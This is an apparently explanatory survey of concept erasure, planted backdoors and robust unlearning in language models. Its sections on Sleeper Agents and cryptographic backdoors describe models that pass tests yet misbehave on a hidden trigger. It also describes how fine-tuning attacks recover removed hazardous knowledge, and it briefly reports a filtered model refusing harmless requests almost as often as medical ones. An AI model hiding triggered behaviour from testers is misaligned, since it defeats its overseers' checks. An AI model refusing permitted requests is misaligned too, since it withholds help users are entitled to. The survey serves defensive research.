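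Perfect erasure was simple here because we knew the whole distribution. The paper's results assume that x can take only a finite number of values and that no value occurs in more than one class. This is reasonable for word vectors, because a language has a finite number of words. It is much less useful for the activations of a language model, since almost every long prompt produces a new vector.

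In practice, researchers train a network to erase the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, minimise a measure of dependence called HSIC (Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion). With suitable settings, its true value is zero only if the vector and the concept are independent. They tested their method, Obliviator, by erasing gender from biographies and race from social-media posts. On fine-tuned BERT models, nonlinear probes could still beat chance by 12 to 14 percentage points after the best earlier method, but could not beat chance after Obliviator.

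This is good evidence that the erasure works against the probes they used, but it isn't a proof. They could only estimate HSIC from a sample. They also continued the erasure until the probes' accuracy was close to chance. Because they used the probes partly to decide when to stop, that accuracy is weaker evidence of how a stronger probe would do.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) also offer a theorem in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder to turn x into z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z and the concept. If the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of the concept, then z is guarded against all readers and keeps as much other information as possible.

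However, independence is one of the theorem's assumptions, and it already means that the concept is gone. The theorem adds that nothing else has been lost. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training isn't guaranteed to reach either condition. They also assume that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, an assumption that often fails. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, a vector that reveals the profession also reveals something about gender. Hazardous virology and ordinary biology are probably even harder to separate.

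*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the general problem largely open. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that guarding against every nonlinear reader without destroying useful information is intractable unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a vector could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to remove information it couldn't decrypt.

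### Behaviours with a hidden trigger

A proof about outputs has to cover every input, including inputs nobody thought to test. A hidden trigger is the hardest case because the model behaves normally on almost all other inputs. If the trigger is a particular phrase of ten tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000, it is one of about 10^47 possible phrases, and random testing is extremely unlikely to find it.

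In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known experiment on this, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors that stayed dormant until a specific trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

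This shows that ordinary safety training can fail to remove such a behaviour, but not that other methods must fail. Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons can help a developer who has a clean earlier copy of the model. Without one, the developer would have to find the trigger from the model alone, and in some cases cryptography rules this out.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, base their main construction on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and others can check the signature but can't forge one. An attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier, so that it gives the answer the attacker wants if one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. With the key, the attacker can turn any input into a trigger by changing it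 slightly.

A tester who can only query the classifier would have to forge a digital signature to find even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge one in a reasonable amount of time, and the signatures that secure internet traffic rely on the same assumption.

For some methods that train on randomly generated features, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that an attacker can hide a backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. This result also depends on cryptographic assumptions. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), a later paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, describes detection as impossible in such cases unless the defender can break standard post-quantum encryption.

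So no efficient audit is guaranteed to find every backdoor, even if it uses interpretability tools. The construction that withstands inspection of the weights needs an attacker who controls the training, and it is for a much simpler kind of model than a language model, so the result doesn't show that backdoors in language models are usually undetectable.

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less power, as Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training can teach a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training to get a recogniser. If the trigger condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail.

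Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was easy, but both stayed at chance when the key was designed to be cryptographically hard to recover.

The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger working. These are usually the hardest thing to get, and having the weights doesn't provide them. The proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger condition, which Kaneko distinguishes from removing the behaviour.

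### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose that a model is supposed to compute 3x + 2, but an attacker has made it answer 100 when x = 10. A user who doesn't know about the tampering can ask for the values at x = 4 and x = 6, which are 14 and 20, and extend the straight line through them to x = 10. This gives 32, the correct answer.

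Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues turn this into a general method. To get the answer for an input x*, they choose two random points on a line through x* and extrapolate from the model's answers at those points. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, so a model that is accurate on average will usually be right about both, even if an attacker has corrupted its answers at x* and everywhere near it. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of the occasional bad answer.

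The proof needs no assumption about how the attacker built the model. The defender can check its average accuracy with random samples. The one assumption that the defender may have to take on trust concerns the true answers, which must be close to a function with a known structure. The paper covers three kinds:

- **Linear functions.** The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n, but errors can grow by a factor of about 20n. With 1,000 inputs, the model's typical answer has to be 20,000 times as accurate as the answer the user wants. If the noise in the true answers is harmless, a better version limits the growth to about n^0.9.
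- **Polynomials.** The same approach works, but with polynomials of degree d the errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d. For 1,000 inputs and degree 3, that is about 700 billion.
- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These are functions of yes-or-no inputs that can be written as a sum of parity patterns, each with a weight above some minimum. They include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

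For Fourier-heavy functions, the defender can build an entire clean model. An attacker who changes the answers to only a few inputs can't change the weight of any pattern much, so all the important patterns are still in the backdoored model. The defender lists them with a standard algorithm, then re-estimates their weights from fresh, trustworthy samples. The attacker's choices have essentially no influence on the new model, because it comes out essentially the same whichever accurate model the defender started from.

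This method guarantees removal, but the guarantee doesn't extend to language models, because nobody has shown that the right continuation of a text is close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a short sum of parity patterns. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that the method can't work without some assumption about the data. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach may one day help with real models.

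### When a defender can catch the trigger in use

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance if it is possible to recognise it when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
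3. The attacker changes the function's answer to the trigger, and may also change it on other inputs, up to a total share q of the distribution.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the changed function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible, because the defender couldn't tell a function with a new backdoor from one whose backdoor the attacker had removed.

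With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if q is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The defender runs the suspicious function on random inputs, uses the results to learn what it should answer on the given input, and compares this with its actual answer. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes mistakes unlikely.

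A rare trigger therefore helps this defender, although it makes advance testing almost hopeless. The fewer inputs an attacker has changed, the less likely the defender is to learn from a corrupted one.

The results are different when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. They also show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class of programs. The proof uses program obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. The attacker can obfuscate the changed function so that the defender learns nothing useful by inspecting it.

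Decision trees are a more encouraging example because reading the mechanism is quicker than learning the function. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and its output depends on the leaf the input reaches. Suppose the original and changed trees each have at most 1,000 leaves, and all inputs are equally likely. Then at most 1% of inputs reach a leaf that holds fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs. If the attacker has changed the output for only one input in a trillion, the changed tree must almost always send the trigger to a far smaller leaf, because changing a larger one would usually alter too many outputs. So the defender only has to run the tree once and reject the input if it reaches a tiny leaf.

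This defence works because a tree's structure shows how many inputs share each path. A transformer's neurons don't divide its inputs so neatly, so researchers would have to turn an explanation of its mechanism into a proof to get a similar guarantee.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to use as little computation as possible to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of very small transformers. The models had one layer of attention and no MLPs, and their task was to output the largest of K numbers.

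The most direct proof is to run the model on every input. If each input consists of four numbers that can each take 64 values, this requires about 16.8 million runs. The result is exact, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the input.

Knowing the mechanism can make the proof much shorter. In a simplified version of the task, suppose the model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to most. If the largest number is 50 and the next largest is 47, the hardest input is 50 with three 47s, since the other numbers then draw the most attention away from the 50. If the model passes that test, it passes for every input with the same two top numbers. One check for each pair of top numbers therefore covers every input, so about 2,000 checks replace 16.8 million runs.

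The proof requires a computer to check from the weights how far the model can depart from the explanation, and to subtract the worst possible effect from the bound, so it doesn't assume that the explanation is correct. A poor explanation therefore gives a weak bound or needs a long calculation. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability research, recommends the method as a test of any mechanistic explanation.

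This also addresses completeness, because anything the researchers leave out of the circuit makes the bound worse. That includes a backup component that could produce the answer by another route, even if nobody knows what it does.

Small unexplained differences between a model and its explanation add up quickly in a proof. Suppose that 100 parts of a model each differ from the explanation by up to 0.1. If the differences are random and unrelated, they will mostly cancel and leave a total of around 1, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 10. Gross and colleagues call these differences structureless errors and identify them as a key obstacle. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for heuristic guarantees about the typical case. These guarantees would be weakest against a planted backdoor, because an attacker who chose the weights could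 deliberately make the errors add up instead of cancelling.

A bound on average accuracy can't rule out a hidden trigger either. Even if a proof showed that a model was right on at least 99.9% of the 16.8 million inputs, up to about 16,800 could still trigger a different behaviour. A proof of absence would have to bound the model's output on every input, and someone would have to define the unwanted behaviour precisely enough for a computer to check. "Help with a cyberattack" is much harder to define this way than "the largest of four numbers".

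Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have also worked on compact proofs, according to *Evaluating Explanations*. The original experiments used models much smaller and simpler than language models. They left out MLPs, where models seem to look up facts, and the rescaling between layers. Even for these models, Gross and colleagues could only slightly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention heads copy.

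## The cost of relearning as a measure of removal

A proof that a model never gives a certain output holds only for one set of weights, and someone who downloads the model can change them. Against someone who does, a developer can promise only that recovering the removed behaviour takes at least as much effort as teaching it to a reference model.

### Two learning curves

Let b be the adversary's budget, measured in training examples, training steps or computing time. Let R(b, θ) be the highest score on the target that any adversary can reach with that budget, starting from the weights θ. Plotting R against b gives each model a relearning curve. The guarantee is

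R(b, θ_unlearned) ≤ R(b, θ_reference) + τ

for every b up to a stated limit, where τ is the largest excess the developer will accept. The earlier definition of removal compared the two models under the same recovery procedure. The curves let the adversary choose the best procedure for each model, but a model that meets the earlier definition also meets this one, with τ equal to the old tolerance.

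Suppose that two models score as follows on a test with four options per question. The numbers are invented:

| Training examples | Unlearned model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 50 | 60% | 27% |
| 500 | 62% | 40% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 60% |

The unlearned model recovers with 50 examples, while the reference model needs 5,000. If τ is 5 points, the guarantee fails at 50 examples, where the gap is 33 points. It holds at 0 and at 5,000, so a developer who tested only before training, or only after a very long attack, would miss the failure. With a better unlearning method, the model might need 500 examples to recover. That is ten times as many as before, but still only a tenth of what it should need if the knowledge were gone.

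Nobody can try every attack, so a measured relearning curve may lie below the true one. The comparison then understates the knowledge left in the unlearned model if the attack on that model was weak, and overstates it if the attack on the reference model was weak. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, reduced this problem by attacking each model at several learning rates and keeping the best score at each number of steps. Training a reference model also takes a lot of compute, which is why the best comparisons use small models.

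### Why unlearned models relearn quickly

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made such a comparison with small image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and then made it unlearn 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a reference model classifies nearly all typical aeroplanes correctly without having seen them, so accuracy on typical ones would show little about whether the network had unlearned them.

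The reference model got slightly under half of the unusual photographs right. Several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the models a little more on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten photographs. The reference model stayed at about 50%, but some of the unlearned models returned to nearly 100%. Since the extra training taught the reference model nothing about those photographs, the information must still have been in the unlearned models' weights.

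The effect was somewhat weaker with new photographs than with the retain set. An adversary who downloads an open model rarely has its original training data, so the retain-set result may overstate what they could do with harmless data alone.

The methods that failed had barely moved the weights. To see what lay between two models, Siddiqui and colleagues mixed their weights:

θ_mixed = (1 − m) · θ_original + m · θ_unlearned

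As m goes from 0 to 1, θ_mixed moves in a straight line from the original model to the other model. Accuracy collapsed in the middle of the line to the reference model, but not on the line to a model unlearned with SCRUB, which pushes the outputs on the forget set away from the original ones. The SCRUB model was still in the same valley of the loss surface as the original.

Researchers who work on sharpness-aware training give a related reason for fast relearning. They think unlearned models tend to sit at a sharp point, where a small change in the weights changes the loss a lot. Suppose unlearning raises a model's ordinary loss on the forget set from 1 to 9 while moving the weights a distance of 2. On the straight path back, the loss falls by an average of 4 per unit of distance. Gradient descent follows steep slopes like this one, and the distance it has to cover is short.

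### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, from 2024, was an early attempt to make the way back harder. It starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning and repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the target, as an adversary would.
2. Measure how uncertain the attacked copy is about the forget set.
3. Change the weights of the original model so that the next attacked copy will be more uncertain.

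Another term keeps the model's internal representations close to the originals so that the model remains useful. Calculating step 3 exactly would require tracing how every weight affects the whole simulated attack, so TAR uses an approximation that needs less computation.

TAR's obvious weakness is that it defends only against the attacks in its simulation and perhaps similar ones. Qi and colleagues defeated it by repeating its developers' own attacks with different random seeds. Siddiqui and colleagues later added TAR to three kinds of unlearned image classifier, and it gave them no extra resistance. That result is weak evidence on its own, because TAR was designed for language models, but it agrees with the other tests.

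Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) simulates only one small step of an attack. Applied to unlearning, it minimises

L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

where δ is the change of length at most ρ that raises the forget loss most. The forget loss rises as the model gets better on the forget set, so δ is the most effective small step towards relearning. If the loss stays low even after that step, the model is in a flat region, and an adversary has to travel further before the training starts to work.

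SAM protects the model only within the distance ρ. Lee and colleagues compared it with a reference model trained on filtered data, using attacks of up to 500 steps. SAM, like RepNoise, lost much of its resistance as the attacks got stronger.

### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, which was to push the weights away from their original values. One of their methods adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains the network on the retain set. Another trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than the older methods, and the pattern held for a larger network and two other image datasets.

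A third method raises the loss halfway between the original and unlearned models, which creates a barrier on the straight path between them. It produced a large barrier but moved the weights comparatively little, and it resisted relearning less than the other two methods. How far the weights moved therefore predicted resistance better than the barrier did. The methods that resisted relearning best were also the least accurate on ordinary test photographs.

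A large distance between the original and unlearned weights still doesn't prove removal. If a developer swaps the positions of thousands of neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, the weights move a long way, but the network computes exactly the same thing, so no knowledge has been removed. A straight line from the original to this rearranged network would probably show a barrier as well. Developers can still treat a small distance as a warning that unlearning was shallow.

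### Changing the minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched a model's activations for the cause of fast relearning. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation on the forget set, and many minor components accounted for the rest.

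For each component v, they measured how much of the change made by unlearning an attack reversed:

recovery = (h_unlearned − h_relearned) · v / (h_unlearned − h_original) · v

If an activation's value along direction v is 10 in the original model, 2 after unlearning and 9 after relearning, the recovery, or the share of the change that relearning reversed, is (2 − 9) / (2 − 10) = 87.5%. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

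A simplified model of training gives a reason. If σ² is the variation along a component, T the number of relearning steps and c a constant, then

recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

For example, suppose cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, the attack has reversed 99% of the change in the dominant component and 5% of the change in the minor one. But after 5,000 steps it has reversed 99% of the minor change too, so the formula predicts only a delay. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that more steps might never suffice. They think minor components carry details specific to each text, so when an adversary trains on related texts, the training signals for those components cancel out.

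Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the main directions of variation before calculating the forget loss, so that the loss can fall only through changes in the minor components. CIR does something similar to the updates themselves, and the two work together. Xiao and colleagues applied both to a loss that turns MLP outputs away from their original direction, then used Deeb and Roger's test, in which the adversary trains on 80% of the facts and answers questions about the rest. These are the accuracies after the attack, in per cent:

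| Method | Security | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, not attacked | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP loss alone | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| With MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| With CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| With CIR and SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| With CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU helps consistently, but it does little without CIR. SAM does better than MCU on security questions but worse on the other two subjects. With NPO, SAM did not help on security, where accuracy after the attack was 57.1% without it and 57.7% with it. The MLP loss with SAM but without CIR has the same five figures for security and for dates, which looks like a copying error.

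The biology test had only about 29 held-out questions, so MCU's 3.3-point gain over CIR is about one question. A control experiment supports the explanation better. When Xiao and colleagues removed random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy on security questions after the attack was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone.

Another test used an adversary who trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. A real adversary with a copy of the original would have no need to do this, but the test was meant to be a stronger attack than ordinary relearning. It recovered less security knowledge from the MCU model (28.7%) than ordinary relearning did.

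Xiao and colleagues had no reference model, so for security and dates their results don't show whether the last few points above chance are leftover knowledge or what any model would gain from the same training. This matters less for biology, where 26.4% is so close to chance that a reference model could hardly have scored much lower.

### Flattening the way back

Gradient descent also slows down where the slope is small. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* describes a method called BECON, which tries to put the model on a plateau as far as the target is concerned. If g is the gradient of the ordinary loss on the target, a training step of length ρ lowers that loss by about

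ρ · ‖g‖

BECON calculates this drop and trains the model to make it smaller.

BECON also tries to make the loss surface much more curved in some directions than in others. For example, the loss ½(100x² + y²) is 100 times as curved along x as along y, so its condition number is 100. A learning rate above 0.02 makes x overshoot zero by more at each step. At a learning rate of 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% a step and takes 69 steps to halve. BECON estimates the largest and smallest curvatures from the gradients of small batches and pushes them apart.

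Three epochs of relearning raised the accuracy of a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with NPO from 26% to 51% on WMDP's biology questions, while a model trained with NPO and BECON stayed at 26%. With 60 forget-set examples, the NPO model reached 63%, close to Zephyr-7B's accuracy before unlearning, and the BECON model reached 36%. The difference is large, but 60 examples is a small amount of relearning data.

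Longer attacks in another experiment show what happens next. Here the target was harmful behaviour in Llama-2-7B, and the table gives the percentage of malicious prompts that got a harmful response after fine-tuning:

| Method | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
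| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON delays the attack, but little of its advantage is left after 50 epochs. An adversary may also be able to avoid the delay by raising the learning rate. A fivefold increase took BECON's figure from 1.0% to 34.3% without adding computing time. A guarantee that limits the adversary to a set number of epochs therefore has to hold for any learning rate.

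The paper proves a lower bound on the loss that remains after t steps. In outline, for all but the smallest learning rates,

remaining excess loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3t) · initial excess loss − a weighted sum of the squared gradients

where κ is the condition number. A large κ and small gradients both make the bound stronger. But the proof assumes a loss shaped like a bowl and an adversary who uses plain gradient descent on all the data at once. The gradients in the sum are also those the adversary meets along the way, and BECON flattens the surface only around the starting point. If the slope steepens after a few steps, the bound may fall below zero and guarantee nothing.

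An adversary can avoid the bad proportions altogether by training differently. In the example above, measuring x in smaller units, x′ = 10x, turns the loss into ½(x′² + y²), and gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 then reaches the minimum in a single step. Common optimisers such as AdamW partly achieve this rescaling by adjusting the step size for each weight. BECON withstood the AdamW attacks in the table for a while, but the theorem doesn't cover that optimiser.

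The BECON experiments had no reference model either. Even with one, a favourable comparison could still mislead, because a plateau could make a model slower to train than one that never learned the target, even though all the knowledge is still in its weights. Such a model would pass a test based on fine-tuning but might fail one based on editing its activations. R(b, θ) therefore has to cover every recovery procedure the budget allows, including those that combine training with other attacks.

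### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues found a way to remove more by discarding the old weights. Their first experiment showed that a model's outputs are a poor guide to its capacity to relearn. They trained a small language model (100 million weights) on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the target for removal. They trained a reference model of the same design on only the English.

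They then trained two students by distillation, in which a student learns to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to every possible next token. The teacher was the reference model, and the training covered both languages. One student started from the original bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both ended up with outputs almost identical to the reference model's.

When Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the student that had started from the bilingual model's weights learned it much faster than the other two. The student that had started from random weights learned at about the same rate as the reference model. They got the same result when a model had to unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Training a student to match the outputs of a real reference model is about the best that behavioural unlearning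 can do, yet the knowledge was still in the weights.

Developers don't normally have a reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues copied an unlearned model instead. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with a standard unlearning method, then distilled the result into a fresh network of the same size. This network relearned Korean far more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases almost as slowly as the reference model.

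The student gets only the teacher's outputs, not its weights. A teacher that suppresses Korean might give every possible next token in a Korean sentence about the same probability, so the student can't learn Korean from it. The teacher's English predictions are still informative, so the student learns English. The bilingual student in the earlier experiment already had the machinery for Korean, so it didn't need to learn anything from its teacher and only had to suppress Korean in its outputs.

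If the teacher's knowledge is poorly suppressed, some of it passes to the student during distillation. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher made with RMU kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the forgotten problems right. The best teacher, trained to make its answers to the forgotten problems as uncertain as possible, scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the forgotten problems. The RMU teacher's student relearned faster than the best teacher's student, though still more slowly than the RMU teacher itself. Suppression also has to work on all the text used for distillation, including any hazardous passages that nobody has labelled.

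The method reduces labelling most. To train a reference model, a developer must search the whole training set and remove everything related to the target. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the data, and distillation used the rest unlabelled. Computation is much harder to reduce, because distilling into a fresh network takes nearly as much as a full training run.

To reduce it, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a fresh network. They call this UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The student's starting weights are

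θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + αβ · N

where N is a set of random weights, α controls the damage and β the amount of noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and gets a little noise. Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches 95% of its teacher's performance on what it should keep, or has gone through the training data once.

They measured how far this closed the gap to the reference model, using the performance P on the target after an attack:

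robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_reference − P_unlearned)

If an attack brings the unlearned model to 80%, the reference model to 40% and the UNDO model to 50%, the robustness is 0.75. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with α, the amount of damage. For arithmetic, the damage made little difference until α reached about 0.55, so a developer would have to find the right α for each target. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference model using 60–80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.

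That is expensive for a large model, but many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, so their extra cost could be little more than that of the unlearning step. However, Lee and colleagues used students of the same design as their teachers, while a company would usually distil into a smaller model.

The results on WMDP are less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with light damage (α = 0.25) to Gemma-2-2B and distilled it on text equal in amount to 0.015% of its original training data. The distilled model resisted relearning better than the unlearned model, but its general knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation, which is plausible, but no one can tell from this experiment whether longer training would fix it. They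 also had no comparison version of Gemma trained without the hazardous material.

Lee, the lead author, now doubts that robust unlearning is possible with little compute. In his view, a network stores capabilities in weights that serve many purposes at once, so removing one capability means rebuilding much of the network. He thinks damaging the network is necessary for this but doesn't guarantee success. He makes an exception for future models that are sparse and fully interpretable.

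His own experiments support the claim for the methods he tried, but the results for CIR and MCU cast some doubt on it. They brought biology accuracy after an attack almost down to chance while barely affecting MMLU, and did far less damage than UNDO. If that result held up under longer attacks and in a comparison with a reference model, it would be a counterexample to the claim. Repeating the experiment on the small bilingual models would test this with little compute.

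### A bound for every attacker

The MCU formula and the BECON theorem both describe an adversary who trains in a particular way, so neither gives a bound for all attackers within a budget. Certified unlearning gives a bound that holds for any budget, but it needs a lot of noise in a large network and covers only the listed records.

Distillation into a fresh network suggests another route to a proof. The student's final weights depend on its random starting weights, the training text, the random choices made in training and the teacher's outputs on that text. If those outputs exactly matched a reference model's, the student would come out exactly as if the reference model had taught it, and no attack of any size could recover more from one student than from the other. This would hold whatever was hidden in the teacher's weights, so the proof wouldn't require finding the mechanism behind the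 target.

Real teachers only come close to this. Small differences in their outputs, spread over billions of tokens, could still carry some of the target to the student. A proof would have to bound how much the student could learn from those differences, but Lee and colleagues offer experiments instead. The argument also fails for UNDO's settings that use less compute, because a partly damaged copy directly retains something from the old weights.

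## Training a model so that knowledge can be deleted

Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network costs almost as much as training a new one. A developer who has to pay for a full training run anyway can use it to keep the target knowledge out of the model, or to confine it to weights that are easy to delete. Neither approach requires finding a mechanism in a finished model.

### Filtering the training data

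The simplest approach is to remove the texts that teach the target from the training data. If a filter caught every such text, training on the remaining data would produce the reference model itself.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep out biology that could help someone make a weapon, and used WMDP's biology questions as the proxy. Their filter has two stages:

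1. A keyword list flags documents that contain at least two of its terms. Another language model drew up the list from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of the training documents pass without further checks.
2. A small classifier scores each flagged document, and the filter removes those above a threshold.

The classifier used less than 1% of the training compute. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage.

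The unfiltered model got about 50% of WMDP's biology questions right. This is a weak baseline, because always picking the longest answer gets 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder versions of the test. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability, without showing it the options.

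The filtered models scored at chance on the version without options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but not as low as models treated with Circuit Breakers, a method applied after training that disrupts activations on hazardous text. Filtering had no visible effect on knowledge outside biology.

Filtering withstood fine-tuning better than disruption did. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on WMDP's biology forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as one would expect if those models had never learned the material.

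O'Brien and colleagues had more success with an attack that alters activations, which raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the version without options. They suspect that the models learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. The filter's keyword list also came from a forget set that closely matches the test. Most developers won't have this advantage, and with a vaguer target the filter would miss more.

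### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If one paragraph of an article contains unwanted material, a document filter has to either discard the whole article or keep the paragraph. A model can still learn from a fragment that is kept. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the model's knowledge of biology, which is closely related. They compared two versions, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model doesn't read it either.

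They first labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder on a larger model. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of about 600 medical features, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a small classifier to imitate these labels, using the text on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" can be a term from medicine or computer security.

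The largest model trained with token removal, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering also lowered biology scores slightly. The effect of filtering grew with model size, from 61 million weights upwards.

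Rathi and Radford then measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered model. At the largest model size, token removal required 13 times as much text as RMU, loss masking three times as much, and document filtering 1.5 times as much. The last figure understates the advantage of document filtering over unlearning with RMU because it measures only the point at which the models caught up. The RMU model improved steeply almost as soon as training began, while the filtered models improved gradually. An adversary who needed only part of the knowledge would therefore get it much sooner from the RMU model.

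One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to recognise dangerous questions about it. In this experiment, the model trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing many more harmless ones. The model trained with document filtering refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Errors in the labels

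The best token classifier still disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random. If the classifier's accuracy is a and a share r of its decisions is flipped, the error rate becomes

a · r + (1 − a) · (1 − r)

With a = 0.89 and r = 0.1, this is about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though this effect levelled off at high error rates.

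A developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by setting it to remove anything even slightly suspicious. The classifier then removes nearly all of the medical text and a good deal of harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. But stricter filters also made the models worse at everything else.

### Routing gradients

Gradient routing allows the target into the training data but controls which weights learn from it. It works in four steps:

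1. Before training, the developer reserves some weights for the target.
2. When the model trains on a text about the target, it uses both the reserved and the general weights to predict the next token, and the software computes a gradient for all of them.
3. A mask multiplies the gradient by 1 for the reserved weights and by 0 for the general ones, so only the reserved weights change.
4. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights or sets them to zero.

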